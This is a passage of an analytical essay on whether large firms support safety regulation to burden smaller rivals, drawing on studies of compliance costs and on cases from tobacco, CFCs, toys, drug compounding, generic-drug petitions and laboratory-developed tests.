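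The companies could choose which safety evidence to provide and when, and Perlman suggests that they did so strategically. This did not require inventing a danger. A company that knew of a real hazard might have stayed quiet until its patent expired and then spoken up, in which case the ban would protect the public but come years late. Perlman's statistics show that profit helps predict when standards tighten, but not that the banned products were safe. Some newer pesticides may well be better for the environment.

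Unlike the pump maker, which wanted an existing requirement enforced, Syngenta asked the government to close a market in which its rivals sold the same chemical. Syngenta could afford to lose that market because its own interest in it had shrunk.

### Climate rules

Climate policy is one of the most studied cases of divided industries. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard argues that companies may support climate rules that raise their own costs. As Macedoni and Weinberger summarize her argument, this happens when some companies in an industry can adjust much more cheaply than others, and the market share they gain is worth more than the cost of complying. Kennard's explanation depends on unequal adjustment costs, as when one power company burns coal and another burns gas. Macedoni and Weinberger's mechanism works even if all firms pay the same amount,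 provided they differ in size.

Recent spending figures fit Kennard's account. According to *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2026), companies listed on American stock exchanges spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. The opponents have more carbon-intensive businesses, and the supporters do more green innovation. An industry-wide average would hide this disagreement. The comparison does not show whether companies develop clean technology because they hope for a rule or support the rule because they already own the technology.

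ExxonMobil shows how hard it is to interpret one company's support for stricter rules. The oil company said in its 2022 report on climate lobbying that it backed the EPA's proposed rule on methane emissions. Macedoni and Weinberger found that the company lobbied for stricter regulation in every case where they could determine its position. They note that ExxonMobil would gain if smaller producers could not afford to comply. But the company also published the 2022 report to show investors and the public that it cared about the climate, and its filings contain only the positions it chose to state.

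### Which firms pay the most to comply

The fixed-cost explanation assumes that compliance is a heavier burden for small companies. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, tested this using the cost estimates that American agencies publish with major rules, such as those on pollution and workplace safety. The yearly cost of these rules rose by about $1 trillion from 1970 to 2018. Over that period, the average small firm faced costs of $9,093 per employee, compared with $5,246 for the average large firm.

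Singla then compared establishments of different sizes in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by about 1.5 percent at small establishments and rose by 1.4 percent at large ones. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on industry concentration, which makes it less likely that some other change in the industry was responsible. Singla estimates that rising regulatory costs explain 31 to 37 percent of the increase in American companies' market power. These effects are large, and they depend on agencies' forecasts of what companies will spend, which may be wrong.

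Small firms paid less per employee for compliance than large ones until the late 1990s, and in retail they continued to pay less after that. This is partly because agencies often exempt small businesses from rules.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured what companies spend on compliance rather than what agencies expect them to spend. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then used government data on about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the share of each company's payroll spent on those tasks. Between 2002 and 2014, the average company spent between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance is defined. By 2014, these wages totaled $239 billion a year, or $289 billion with equipment included.

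The share of payroll spent on compliance was highest for companies with around 500 employees, about 47 percent above that of the smallest companies and 18 percent above that of the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to companies losing exemptions as they grow. They attribute the fall beyond 500 employees to fixed costs, since a large company can give the work to specialists who handle it for the whole business. They found no sign that regulators' enforcement efforts explained the pattern.

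Singla's definition of a small firm usually includes companies with several hundred employees, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest that a large company's most heavily burdened competitors are often medium-sized ones that have outgrown the exemptions. A new rule that exempts the smallest firms can still help the largest by burdening these medium-sized competitors. However, Trebbi and colleagues' measure leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. It also covers only existing companies, so it misses anyone who decided that entry would cost too much.

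### What the statistics leave open about motive

A large company may support a strict rule because it wants its smaller rivals to close, it already meets the standard, it fears that a competitor's accident would frighten its own customers, or its managers think the rule is right. Any of these reasons could produce the correlation between size and support. Macedoni and Weinberger tried to rule out some alternatives by controlling for lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of social and environmental performance, and the effect of size remained. But a company's environmental rating is a crude measure of what its managers believe, and its research budget is weak evidence of whether they want to advertise their reliability.

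Singla compared the positions that companies took on rules in their public comments to agencies from 2003 to 2018. Large companies opposed rules that applied only to them 64.5 percent of the time, but when a rule also covered small companies, they supported it 81 percent of the time. Support was higher where the costs fell more heavily on small firms, even after accounting for differences between companies and between rules. This is consistent with large companies trying to raise their rivals' costs.

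A company that wanted safer products would likely do the same. A rule that exempts small producers leaves their hazards in place, so a company that believes in the rule has good reason to want it extended to them. A company may also simply think it unfair to carry a burden that its competitors escape. Public comments and lobbying reports are not enough to tell these reasons apart, and they omit what companies say in private or through a trade association. Individual cases at least show what a company had invested before it spoke and what happened after it got the rule it wanted.

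### Cigarettes, refrigerants and toys

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, was the bill's loudest supporter, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The company had asked for FDA regulation for most of the decade. It negotiated over the bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group. In Yandle's terms, the company was the bootlegger and the group was the Baptist. Macedoni and Weinberger recount that the fiercest opposition came from smaller competitors, including R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard. Philip Morris's main investment was in the Marlboro brand, which had about 40 percent of the market, and it had opened a $350 million research center in Virginia in 2007.

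The law required testing and reporting and restricted advertising. It let cigarettes on sale in February 2007 stay on the market, but newer products needed the FDA's permission. R.J. Reynolds had billions of dollars in sales and could afford the paperwork, so compliance costs alone do not explain its opposition. The limits on advertising and new products explain it better, because they make it harder to take customers from an established brand. The FDA charges fees based on market share, so Philip Morris pays the most.

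Marlboro still had just over 40 percent of the market a decade later. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, leaving fewer large competitors, though the law may not have been the reason. The smoking rate among American adults fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 12 percent in the early 2020s. The rate had already been falling for decades, and Congress raised the federal cigarette tax in the same year it passed the law, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to the FDA.

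In 1986 DuPont called for international limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it had itself made for half a century. CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, and by the 1980s DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, DuPont researched substitutes. It put the work aside around 1980 because customers would not pay several times more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. It opposed regulation for years before changing its position in 1986. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by the end of the century.

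DuPont seems to have decided to stop making CFCs partly because of new scientific evidence, and probably also because it expected a large market for substitutes. In early March 1988, the company refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, and within days DuPont announced that it would end production. This timing makes it harder to conclude that DuPont planned the ban in order to sell substitutes, although it then invested heavily in them.

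The safety benefit is clear. Governments later tightened the treaty into a near-total ban, and scientists advising the United Nations expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. Existing producers also benefited. The US government divided the remaining production rights according to each company's 1986 output, which shut out newcomers while prices rose. Congress then taxed the chemicals, partly to recover the windfall. The British company ICI and others also developed substitutes, so DuPont did not have the new market to itself. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too.

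In 2007 Mattel recalled more than two million toys because of lead paint, which had been illegal on toys since 1978. The large toy makers, through their trade association, then asked the federal government to require safety testing for all toys. In 2008 Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which lowered the limits on lead and required manufacturers to have children's products tested by accredited laboratories. Mattel already had its own laboratories and lobbied to use them instead of outside ones. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted permission, under conditions meant to protect the testers from company pressure.

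Small toy makers had no laboratories and had to pay an outside one to test each product, even if they made only a few hundred units. A group of handmade-toy makers protested that the law would put them out of business for a problem that Mattel and other large importers had caused. The commission postponed much of the testing requirement until the end of 2011. Toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 34 in 2011, by the commission's count. Some of that decline came while the testing rules were still on hold, and large retailers had begun to demand their own tests. In 2011 Congress relaxed some of the outside testing requirements for manufacturers with small production runs and less than about $1 million in yearly revenue.

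## Drug companies and their unapproved competitors

Getting a new drug approved in the United States costs far more than the laboratory test whose price the handmade-toy makers protested, so drug companies have more to defend once they have paid. A company must show the FDA that its drug is safe and effective and that it can manufacture the drug consistently. The evidence of safety and effectiveness comes from laboratory studies and human trials, usually including one or two large controlled trials. In fiscal year 2026 the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review an application with clinical data. In a 2020 study in the medical journal JAMA, Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated that companies spent a median of $985 million on research and development for each new drug, counting failed projects and the cost of capital.

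Selling an unapproved drug is generally illegal, so approval works as a license. Unapproved drugs still reach American patients because some old drugs predate the modern rules and pharmacies may mix certain drugs themselves. When the FDA removes unapproved versions of a drug, the company with the approved version gains as the certified pump maker does. It may gain more, because its rivals cannot easily return. For five years after the first approval of a new active ingredient, competitors can't use that company's trials to get their own versions approved, and patents often last longer.

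### Colchicine

Colchicine, a gout treatment, is older than the FDA. Congress began requiring proof that drugs were safe in 1938 and proof that they were effective in 1962, but several manufacturers went on selling colchicine tablets without approval. In 2006 the FDA started the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which pressed the makers of such drugs to apply for approval or stop selling them. Officials told The Rheumatologist that their review of Synthroid, an old thyroid drug, had uncovered problems with how well the body absorbed it.

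URL Pharma applied for FDA approval of colchicine. Its main trial lasted one week and had 185 participants, according to U.S. Pharmacist (2020), and the company also studied how the drug interacts with other medicines. In 2009 the FDA approved its brand, Colcrys, and gave it three years of exclusivity for gout flares and seven for a rare inherited fever. URL Pharma then sued to get other companies' colchicine off the market, according to a 2013 JAMA commentary quoted by The People's Pharmacy. In 2010 the FDA ordered the remaining unapproved colchicine tablets off the market.

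Colchicine was dangerous. The FDA had reviewed reports of 169 deaths among people who took it by mouth, 117 of them at normal doses. About half of those 117 people were also taking clarithromycin, an antibiotic that makes colchicine build up in the body. URL Pharma's trial found that a low dose relieved gout flares about as well as the traditional high dose, and that 23 percent of patients on the low dose had diarrhea, compared with 77 percent on the high dose. But these findings were about colchicine itself and gave no particular reason to think that other companies' tablets were worse than URL Pharma's. New instructions on every company's bottles would have addressed the same dangers.

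After adjusting for inflation and rebates, Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, paid $0.24 a pill for colchicine in 2008, $4.20 after the approval and $4.66 in 2015. RheumNow reports these figures from a study led by Natalie McCormick of Massachusetts General Hospital, which found that Medicaid's spending on the drug rose by 2,833 percent. By 2019 more than six companies made generic colchicine, yet it still cost over $4.74 a pill, according to The Rheumatologist. A pill that combined colchicine with a second gout drug had cost about $0.70 throughout.

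In a 2023 study of people with employer health insurance, Dan Ly and colleagues found that colchicine use fell by 17 percent in the first year after the price increase. Over a decade, use fell by 27 percent and emergency visits for gout rose by about 40 percent. The study had no control group, as UCLA Health notes, and the mix of patients may have changed, so the price increase may not be the only cause.

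Colchicine was an extreme case, but prices rose for other drugs in the program too. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2017) followed 34 drugs for two years before and after the FDA acted or a company won approval. The median price increase was 37 percent, and the number of drugs in shortage rose from 17 to 25. The Department of Health and Human Services ended the program in November 2020, then reversed that decision in May 2021.

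### Makena

Makena is a brand of hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to women who had already had a preterm birth. Pharmacies had compounded the hormone for years, meaning they prepared it from its ingredients, usually for a particular patient.

KV Pharmaceutical agreed to pay about $200 million for the rights to Makena. The US National Institutes of Health, not KV, had funded the trial that persuaded doctors to use the hormone. In that trial of 463 women, published in 2003, 36 percent of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those who received a placebo. In February 2011 the FDA granted Makena accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it completes a further trial. KV also received seven years of exclusivity.

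Pharmacies had charged $10 to $20 for an injection, and KV planned to charge $1,500. KV sent the pharmacies letters saying that the FDA would take action if they kept making the hormone. The FDA publicly contradicted this, Good Morning America reported, and said it would not act against pharmacies that filled valid prescriptions for individual patients with safe, properly made products. After heavy criticism, KV cut the price to $690, according to RAPS (2012), a professional society for regulatory specialists. A full course takes about 20 injections, so it cost about $13,800 at the reduced price and $200 to $400 from a pharmacy.

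KV sued the FDA in July 2012. According to the FDA's (2012) brief in response, KV wanted the court to make the agency take enforcement action against pharmacies and block imports of the active ingredient. KV told RAPS that the unapproved versions created "unlawful barriers to access to Makena". *Blaming FDA's Enforcement Discretion, Company Files for Bankruptcy* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that KV filed for bankruptcy in August and blamed the FDA's lack of enforcement. On September 6 a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit. *KV Takes a Hit With the Dismissal of Its Case Against FDA* (Karst, 2012) called the ruling a blow to the company's effort to restore its exclusivity.

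KV had given the FDA test results that it said showed uneven quality in the pharmacies' products. According to RAPS, the FDA tested samples itself and found no major safety problems, although it said approved drugs offer greater assurance. A couple of weeks after publishing that finding, the agency said it could act against pharmacies that made large quantities, as Pink Sheet's *FDA Helps Makena With Statement Against High-Volume Compounding* reported.

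A month after KV lost in court, health officials traced an outbreak of fungal meningitis to steroid injections from a compounding pharmacy in Massachusetts. The outbreak made hundreds of people ill and killed more than 60. The injections were unrelated to Makena, but they showed how much harm an unsafe compounder could do. KV was right that large-scale compounding of injections could be dangerous, even though it was wrong about the evidence on its own rivals.

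The second trial that the FDA had required involved about 1,700 women, most of them outside the United States. Its results came out in 2019. Among women who received the drug, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo, a difference well within chance, and their babies were no healthier. FDA staff proposed to withdraw approval in 2020, Makena's owner at the time contested the proposal, and the agency withdrew approval in April 2023. If KV had won its lawsuit, insurers and patients would have paid $690 for each injection of a drug that was not shown to work in the larger trial. The pharmacies' cheaper version was also unproven, and no pharmacy had a reason to test it.

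### Copies of weight-loss drugs

The compounding dispute over weight-loss drugs is much larger. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. These GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that regulates blood sugar and appetite. American law bars compounders from making what is essentially a copy of an approved drug, but it suspends the ban while the drug is on the FDA's shortage list. The dates below come from two rulings that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued on August 27, 2026. *Outsourcing Facilities Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) concerns Lilly's drugs, and a companion decision concerns Novo's.

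| Drug | Company | Approved | Shortage began | FDA's final decision that the shortage was over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozempic | Novo Nordisk | December 2017 | August 2022 | February 2025 |
| Wegovy | Novo Nordisk | June 2021 | March 2022 | February 2025 |
| Mounjaro | Eli Lilly | May 2022 | December 2022 | December 2024 |
| Zepbound | Eli Lilly | November 2023 | April 2024 | December 2024 |

Unlike KV, both companies had run large trials of their own. In one Novo trial of more than 17,000 people, semaglutide reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 percent. Lilly also spent about $23 billion on factories while its drugs were in shortage, but it would have needed them anyway to meet demand.

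The copies made up an estimated 30 percent of the GLP-1 weight-loss market in 2024, according to the National Consumers League, which supports the FDA's position.

In August 2024 Lilly asked the FDA to add tirzepatide to a list of drugs that are "demonstrably difficult to compound", and Novo made the same request for semaglutide in October. Compounders may not make a drug on that list even during a shortage, so the companies were asking for a tighter rule, not just enforcement of existing ones. In *Full of sound and fury, signifying nothing* (2024), the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding dismissed both requests as self-serving. In a November 2024 letter to the FDA, it questioned whether safety was Novo's motive, because the company had waited two and a half years to make its request.

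The timing fits a commercial motive. A company that sells everything it can make loses little to copies, but once its factories catch up with demand, each copy sold may replace one of its own sales. However, the copies had only recently reached millions of people, so the danger was growing too.

Novo also petitioned the FDA to keep semaglutide off a separate list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use even when there is no shortage. These facilities are large compounders that register with the FDA, follow manufacturing standards and can supply clinics in bulk. Their trade association replied that the petition was anticompetitive and demanded a statement of its economic effects. Novo Nordisk (2025) denied the charge and argued that costs were irrelevant because the only legal test is whether patients have a clinical need for the compounded drug.

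#### Evidence that the copies were unsafe

In its petition, Novo cited its own test of a sample from an outsourcing facility. The test found two impurities, at 0.11 and 0.08 percent. Computer modeling predicted that impurities of the second kind could provoke an immune reaction. Novo had an obvious interest in the result, and a prediction about one sample doesn't show that patients were harmed.

The FDA's evidence is more useful. By May 31, 2026, the agency had received 990 reports of adverse events with compounded semaglutide and more than 730 with compounded tirzepatide. It says it can't always tell whether the drug caused the event, and that many of the events resemble the known side effects of the approved drugs. It also expects that many events went unreported, since ordinary pharmacies don't have to report them. The counts therefore can't show whether the copies are riskier than the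 originals. In other reports, patients measured out the wrong dose themselves, and some needed hospital care.

Inspections found more direct evidence of poor quality. In a January 2026 letter, the FDA said Boothwyn Pharmacy had distributed tirzepatide that failed sterility testing and semaglutide that did not match the strength on its label. In an April letter to the outsourcing facility ProRx, the FDA described serious deficiencies in its sterile production and noted that the company had recalled both drugs in October 2025. These findings do not show how common such problems were among compounders, but they are much stronger than anything the FDA found in the pharmacies' version of Makena.

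#### Rulings and enforcement

The compounders sued over both FDA decisions that the shortages had ended. They argued that the agency should have held a formal public comment period and had misjudged the supply. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the FDA without deciding whether a comment period was necessary, because the compounders had been able to make their case anyway. The court noted that they had sent the FDA at least 34 submissions in the semaglutide dispute. The FDA had relied mainly on Novo's figures for production, stock and orders. Novo knew those figures best but also stood to gain most from a finding that the shortage was over. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the court found it reasonable to give the manufacturers' data more weight than the compounders' evidence.

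In May 2026 the FDA proposed to keep semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, off the list of ingredients for outsourcing facilities. FDA's *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need* (2026) follows Novo in leaving cost out of the decision. The facilities had argued that 5 to 15 percent of patients respond unusually strongly to semaglutide and need lower doses than the approved ones. The FDA replied that the figure does not appear in the study they cited, and that Novo already sells weaker pens. The FDA also said that unnecessary compounding would undermine the drug approval process, a reason unrelated to the quality of any copy.

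Many compounders had meanwhile changed their products. Ordinary pharmacies may still alter an approved drug if the prescriber decides the change makes a significant difference for a particular patient, and some began adding vitamins. On September 18, 2026, the FDA warned Empower Pharmacy in Houston that adding vitamin B12 or niacinamide, a form of vitamin B3, is not enough to make a copy different. The agency noted that many prescriptions carried identical justifications. According to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*, the agency complained that Empower was making copies in "inordinate amounts".

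The FDA also sent 30 warning letters in February 2026 to companies that advertise the copies online, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. That month the telehealth company Hims & Hers dropped its plan to sell a copy of Novo's Wegovy pill after legal threats. It had planned to charge $49 a month, according to Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies*, while Novo charged people without insurance $149 for the lowest dose.

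Enforcement has not removed the copies. In July 2026 nearly one in five GLP-1 patients was still taking a cheaper alternative (Bilodeau 2026, *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market*). Prices also fell, whereas colchicine's rose. Wegovy's list price was about $1,349 a month, but in March 2025 Novo began selling it directly to patients without insurance for $499, and by November it charged them $349. Novo was competing with Lilly as well as with the copies, and the Trump administration was pressing both companies to lower prices, so it is hard to say how much the copies contributed to the cut. Some patients still lost a cheaper product. Supporters of compounding continue to cite access, price and individual needs, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported from a November industry conference in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*.

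### Petitions against generic drugs

In the first three cases, the approved company's rivals were selling products that the FDA had never approved. Brand-name companies also try to stop competitors that are applying for approval. A generic maker doesn't have to repeat the original trials and mainly has to show that the body absorbs its version the same way as the brand-name drug. It can enter the market once the brand's patents and exclusivity no longer block it.

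Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refuse an action. When a brand-name company files one against a generic, it has already paid for its own trials and sold the drug for years without generic competition. According to *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, its petition typically asks the FDA to require more tests of the generic or questions whether the body absorbs it the same way as the brand-name drug. Filing a petition costs little compared with running a trial, and each month of delay on a popular drug can be worth tens of millions of dollars to the company.

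In 2007 Congress set a deadline for the FDA to answer petitions that could delay a generic, first 180 days and later 150, and allowed the agency to reject those meant mainly to delay. These are called 505(q) petitions, after the section of the law. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016) reported that brand-name companies filed 92 percent of them between 2011 and 2015. The FDA denied 92 percent of all the petitions from those years, and 98 percent of those filed within six months of the end of a patent or exclusivity period. In the previous decade, it denied 81 percent of brand-name companies' petitions and 72 percent of those from generic companies.

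These denials are the best independent evidence on the safety claims, because the FDA has the generic maker's data and its own scientists. A denial does not prove bad faith, since a company can honestly worry about a generic and be wrong. But if companies filed petitions only when they found a problem, the FDA would be unlikely to reject almost all of those filed just before a generic could enter the market.

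The delay that petitions cause is harder to measure than how often they are denied. Feldman, in *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour “Citizen Petitions” Filed to Slow Generic*, examined 249 petitions and found four that were very probably the last obstacle to a generic. The FDA has also told Congress that pending petitions delayed only a small number of approvals. But Feldman counted only cases in which the cause was clear, so the true number may be higher.

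The Federal Trade Commission alleged that ViroPharma made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three court cases between 2006 and 2012 to hold off generic versions of Vancocin, its antibiotic capsule for a severe intestinal infection. The FDA rejected the company's petition in April 2012 and approved generics the same day. The Commission estimated that the delay cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. The courts dismissed the Commission's lawsuit without deciding whether the petitions were a sham, because the agency had sued years after the conduct ended and could not show that the conduct was about to resume.

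### Enforcing a rule and blocking an applicant

Enforcement against an unapproved product applies the same condition to everyone. In the pump example, it stops a rival that has refused to buy a certificate. A petition against a generic is more like an objection to the certificate itself, made while the rival has applied and is waiting for an answer. The rival will pay the cost the law requires, and the incumbent is asking the government to raise that cost or postpone the decision.

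The safety arguments also differ. The FDA doesn't review compounded drugs before patients take them, so enforcement can remove a danger that the agency would otherwise find only through inspections or injuries. The FDA does review generics before they are sold, so a petition protects patients only if it contains information that the reviewers would have missed. The denial rate suggests that this is rare.

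Drug companies sometimes ask for more than enforcement of existing law. KV asked the FDA to enforce the law against pharmacies, but it also wanted to block imports of the ingredient, which would have stopped lawful compounding too. Novo and Lilly asked for a ban that would apply even when they could not supply their patients.

Exclusivity complicates the comparison further. Compounders of tirzepatide could not realistically seek approval, because Lilly's exclusivity lasts until 2027 and its patents last longer. Enforcement in such a case holds rivals to a common standard, but it also protects a legal monopoly that Congress intended as a reward for conducting trials.

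### Whether enforcement pays for evidence

The strongest defense of the companies is that this reward gives them a reason to run trials. Anyone can use a trial's results once they are public. If a company pays hundreds of millions of dollars to learn that a drug works, and a pharmacy that paid nothing for the trial can sell the same ingredient, the price will fall toward the cost of manufacture and the company will not recover its money. The next company will foresee this and not run the trial. The FDA accepts this argument. In its 2019 guidance on outsourcing facilities, which Novo quoted in its petition, the agency warned that compounding for economic reasons would reduce companies' incentive to seek approval.

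Weight-loss drugs best support the argument that sellers of unapproved copies benefit from trials they didn't fund. Novo and Lilly paid for large trials that doctors and patients value, and the companies that sold copies used the results to attract customers. In June 2026 the FDA sent letters to 25 telehealth companies, some of which had described their compounded drugs as containing clinically studied ingredients, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). But nearly three years of lawful copying didn't stop Novo or Lilly from investing. A temporary exception for shortages seems to harm incentives much less than permanently tolerating copies would, perhaps because the companies could not have made those sales themselves.

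The promise of a protected market led to a trial of colchicine, and doctors learned from it to use a lower dose. Decades of unregulated competition had not produced that knowledge, but the public paid a great deal for it. Medicaid and Medicare claims for colchicine exceeded $340 million in 2017 alone. A 2018 study in JAMA Internal Medicine put the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind that supports approval of a new drug, at $19 million, and most such trials are larger than URL Pharma's. Not all of the $340 million went to URL Pharma or its successor, and the trial might have failed, but it is hard to believe that the company needed to raise the price more than fifteenfold to run a one-week study.

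Companies usually ran no new trials for the other drugs in the program. Gupta, Ross and colleagues found that nearly 90 percent of the approvals they studied relied on reviews of existing research or on tests of absorption. Enforcement may have improved manufacturing and labeling, but it produced little evidence that these drugs worked. Ross wanted to repair the program rather than end it. The Rheumatologist reported that Ross and colleagues had proposed approving old drugs only if the company guaranteed supply and price. The FDA probably lacks the authority to require such guarantees.

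Makena partly supports the defense. The public had paid for the first trial, so the high price was not a reward for that evidence. The FDA required the trial that showed the drug did not work as a condition of approval, and the drug's owners paid for it. Pharmacies had sold the hormone for years without testing it. The requirement produced the evidence even though KV never got the full enforcement it wanted. Sales of the brand presumably helped its later owners finish the trial, though.

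The defense does not extend to most petitions against generics. Congress already gives a company a period of protection in which to recover the cost of its trials, and generics arrive when that protection ends or a court finds that it does not apply. Delaying generics further with unfounded petitions might slightly increase the incentive to develop drugs, but it would reward the companies best at delay, whether or not they had run good trials. Congress could strengthen that incentive more fairly by lengthening exclusivity for everyone.

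## Medical device and diagnostics companies

Companies that copy approved drugs usually rely on a narrow or temporary exception to the law. Makers of medical test kits have competed for half a century with laboratories that use a much broader exception, and many of those laboratories are also their customers.

A hospital laboratory testing a tumor for a mutation can buy a kit from a manufacturer or design its own test. A test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses is called a laboratory-developed test, or LDT. Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976, and the agency long held that this covered both kits and LDTs, but it generally enforced the rules only against kit makers. The FDA (2014) explained in a letter that early LDTs were mostly simple tests, or tests for rare diseases, which doctors used for patients in their own institution. By 2014, corporations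 were selling complex LDTs nationwide, and laboratories often used their own tests even where an approved kit existed.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A class III test kit needs premarket approval, and the application fee alone is $636,732 in fiscal year 2027, according to Gayed's *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (2026), an article in an investor newsletter. Most class II kits need only a 510(k) notification, which has a fee of $28,653 and in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A laboratory using its own test pays neither fee. It must follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), under which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees laboratories' staff, procedures and quality control but does not review each test before patients receive it.

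### Genentech's petition

Genentech, a California biotechnology company, sold Herceptin, a drug for breast cancer patients whose tumors make too much of a protein called HER2. In December 2008 it filed a citizen petition asking the FDA to regulate every test that doctors use to choose a treatment according to the test's risk, whoever made it. According to Welch's post on a law school blog, Genentech argued that laboratories could make claims about their tests that kit makers would have to prove to the FDA, which endangered patients and discouraged companies from seeking approval. The Gray Sheet's *Genentech Petition Rekindles Debate On Lab-Developed Test Regulation* reported that Genentech wanted the agency to penalize laboratories that sold tests without enough evidence for their claims about treatment.

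Genentech did not sell test kits, but Roche, its majority owner, did. Earlier that year Roche had bought Ventana, which made kits for examining tumor tissue. Genentech also had a direct interest in HER2 test results, because a patient with a false negative would not get Herceptin and one with a false positive would probably not benefit from it. The Coalition for 21st Century Medicine opposed the petition. In a statement published by CLP, a laboratory trade magazine, it pointed out that the claims Genentech called unsubstantiated concerned tests that affected the use of Genentech's own products.

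Inaccurate testing was a real concern despite Genentech's interest in the outcome. In 2007 an expert panel from two American medical societies estimated that about 20 percent of HER2 testing might be inaccurate. That estimate covered HER2 testing in general, including tests done with approved kits, so requiring approval for LDTs would have addressed only part of the problem. Kathy Hudson of the Center for Genetics and Public Policy, which had no drug to sell, supported Genentech's petition almost immediately, according to GINA Watch's *Is Genentech attempting to stifle competition in personalized medicine?* (2008).

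Laboratories replied that they were already regulated. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2009), whose members run many of the country's molecular testing laboratories, argued that CLIA, professional accreditation and New York State's review of tests were enough, and that nobody had shown systemic problems with LDTs. It said that most molecular tests had started as LDTs, and that laboratories could update them quickly as research advanced. It argued that a federal system like New York's, where reviews routinely took many months and sometimes two years, would keep useful tests from patients. The Coalition added that published research could establish a test's accuracy without FDA approval, and that the Federal Trade Commission could already act against false claims.

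The FDA told Genentech in June 2009 that the agency needed more time to respond. It did so in July 2014, when it also denied a petition from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, asking it to stop regulating laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). The agency then proposed to phase in oversight of the tests but shelved the plan in November 2016.

### What the kit makers wanted

AdvaMedDx, the diagnostics division of the main American device trade group, AdvaMed, has consistently asked for the FDA to have authority over laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). Ray's *Alternative Proposals for Lab Test Regulation* (2016), which compared the industry's positions, reported that AdvaMedDx saw proposals to let the FDA regulate only some LDTs as inconsistent with its policy. In 2021, when the Biden administration reversed a Trump-era policy against requiring premarket review of LDTs, AdvaMed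 welcomed the change and said all test developers "should be subject to the same FDA standards and processes".

This is what the theory predicts for firms that have paid for approval while their rivals have not. But the kit makers also wanted the standards themselves to become easier to meet. In its comments on the FDA's proposed LDT rule, AdvaMedDx (2023) supported the agency's authority and called for the VALID Act, a bill that would have put kits and LDTs under one new risk-based system. The trade group also wanted the FDA to let companies make planned changes to a test without applying again each time, and to simplify the process for other low-risk changes. AdvaMedDx (2024) later told Congress that it supported expanding the use of outside reviewers, who handled only 18 device notifications in 2023, while the FDA received more than 3,200. Easier approval would help newcomers too, so an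 incumbent that only wanted to keep them out would have opposed it.

Laboratories are kit makers' customers as well as their rivals. They buy instruments, chemicals and sometimes the kits on which LDTs are based, so a rule that closed down LDTs would cost kit makers some sales. Some AdvaMedDx members had obtained FDA authorization for LDTs of their own. In 2015 Roche, Abbott and Becton Dickinson joined LabCorp, the Mayo Clinic and ARUP Laboratories in proposing a shared system in which the FDA would oversee how companies develop tests and CMS would oversee how laboratories run them.

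### The 2024 rule and the courts

In May 2024 the FDA issued a final rule stating that laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) are medical devices. The American Hospital Association reported that the agency planned to phase out its exemption for LDTs over four years because it was concerned that some were inaccurate or performed worse than approved kits. The FDA said it knew of many LDTs that had harmed patients or might have done so, including tests used to select cancer treatments, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *FDA takes action aimed at helping to ensure the safety and effectiveness*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, supported the rule, partly because the public would learn which LDTs existed (CSPI's *FDA finalizes much-needed rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests*).

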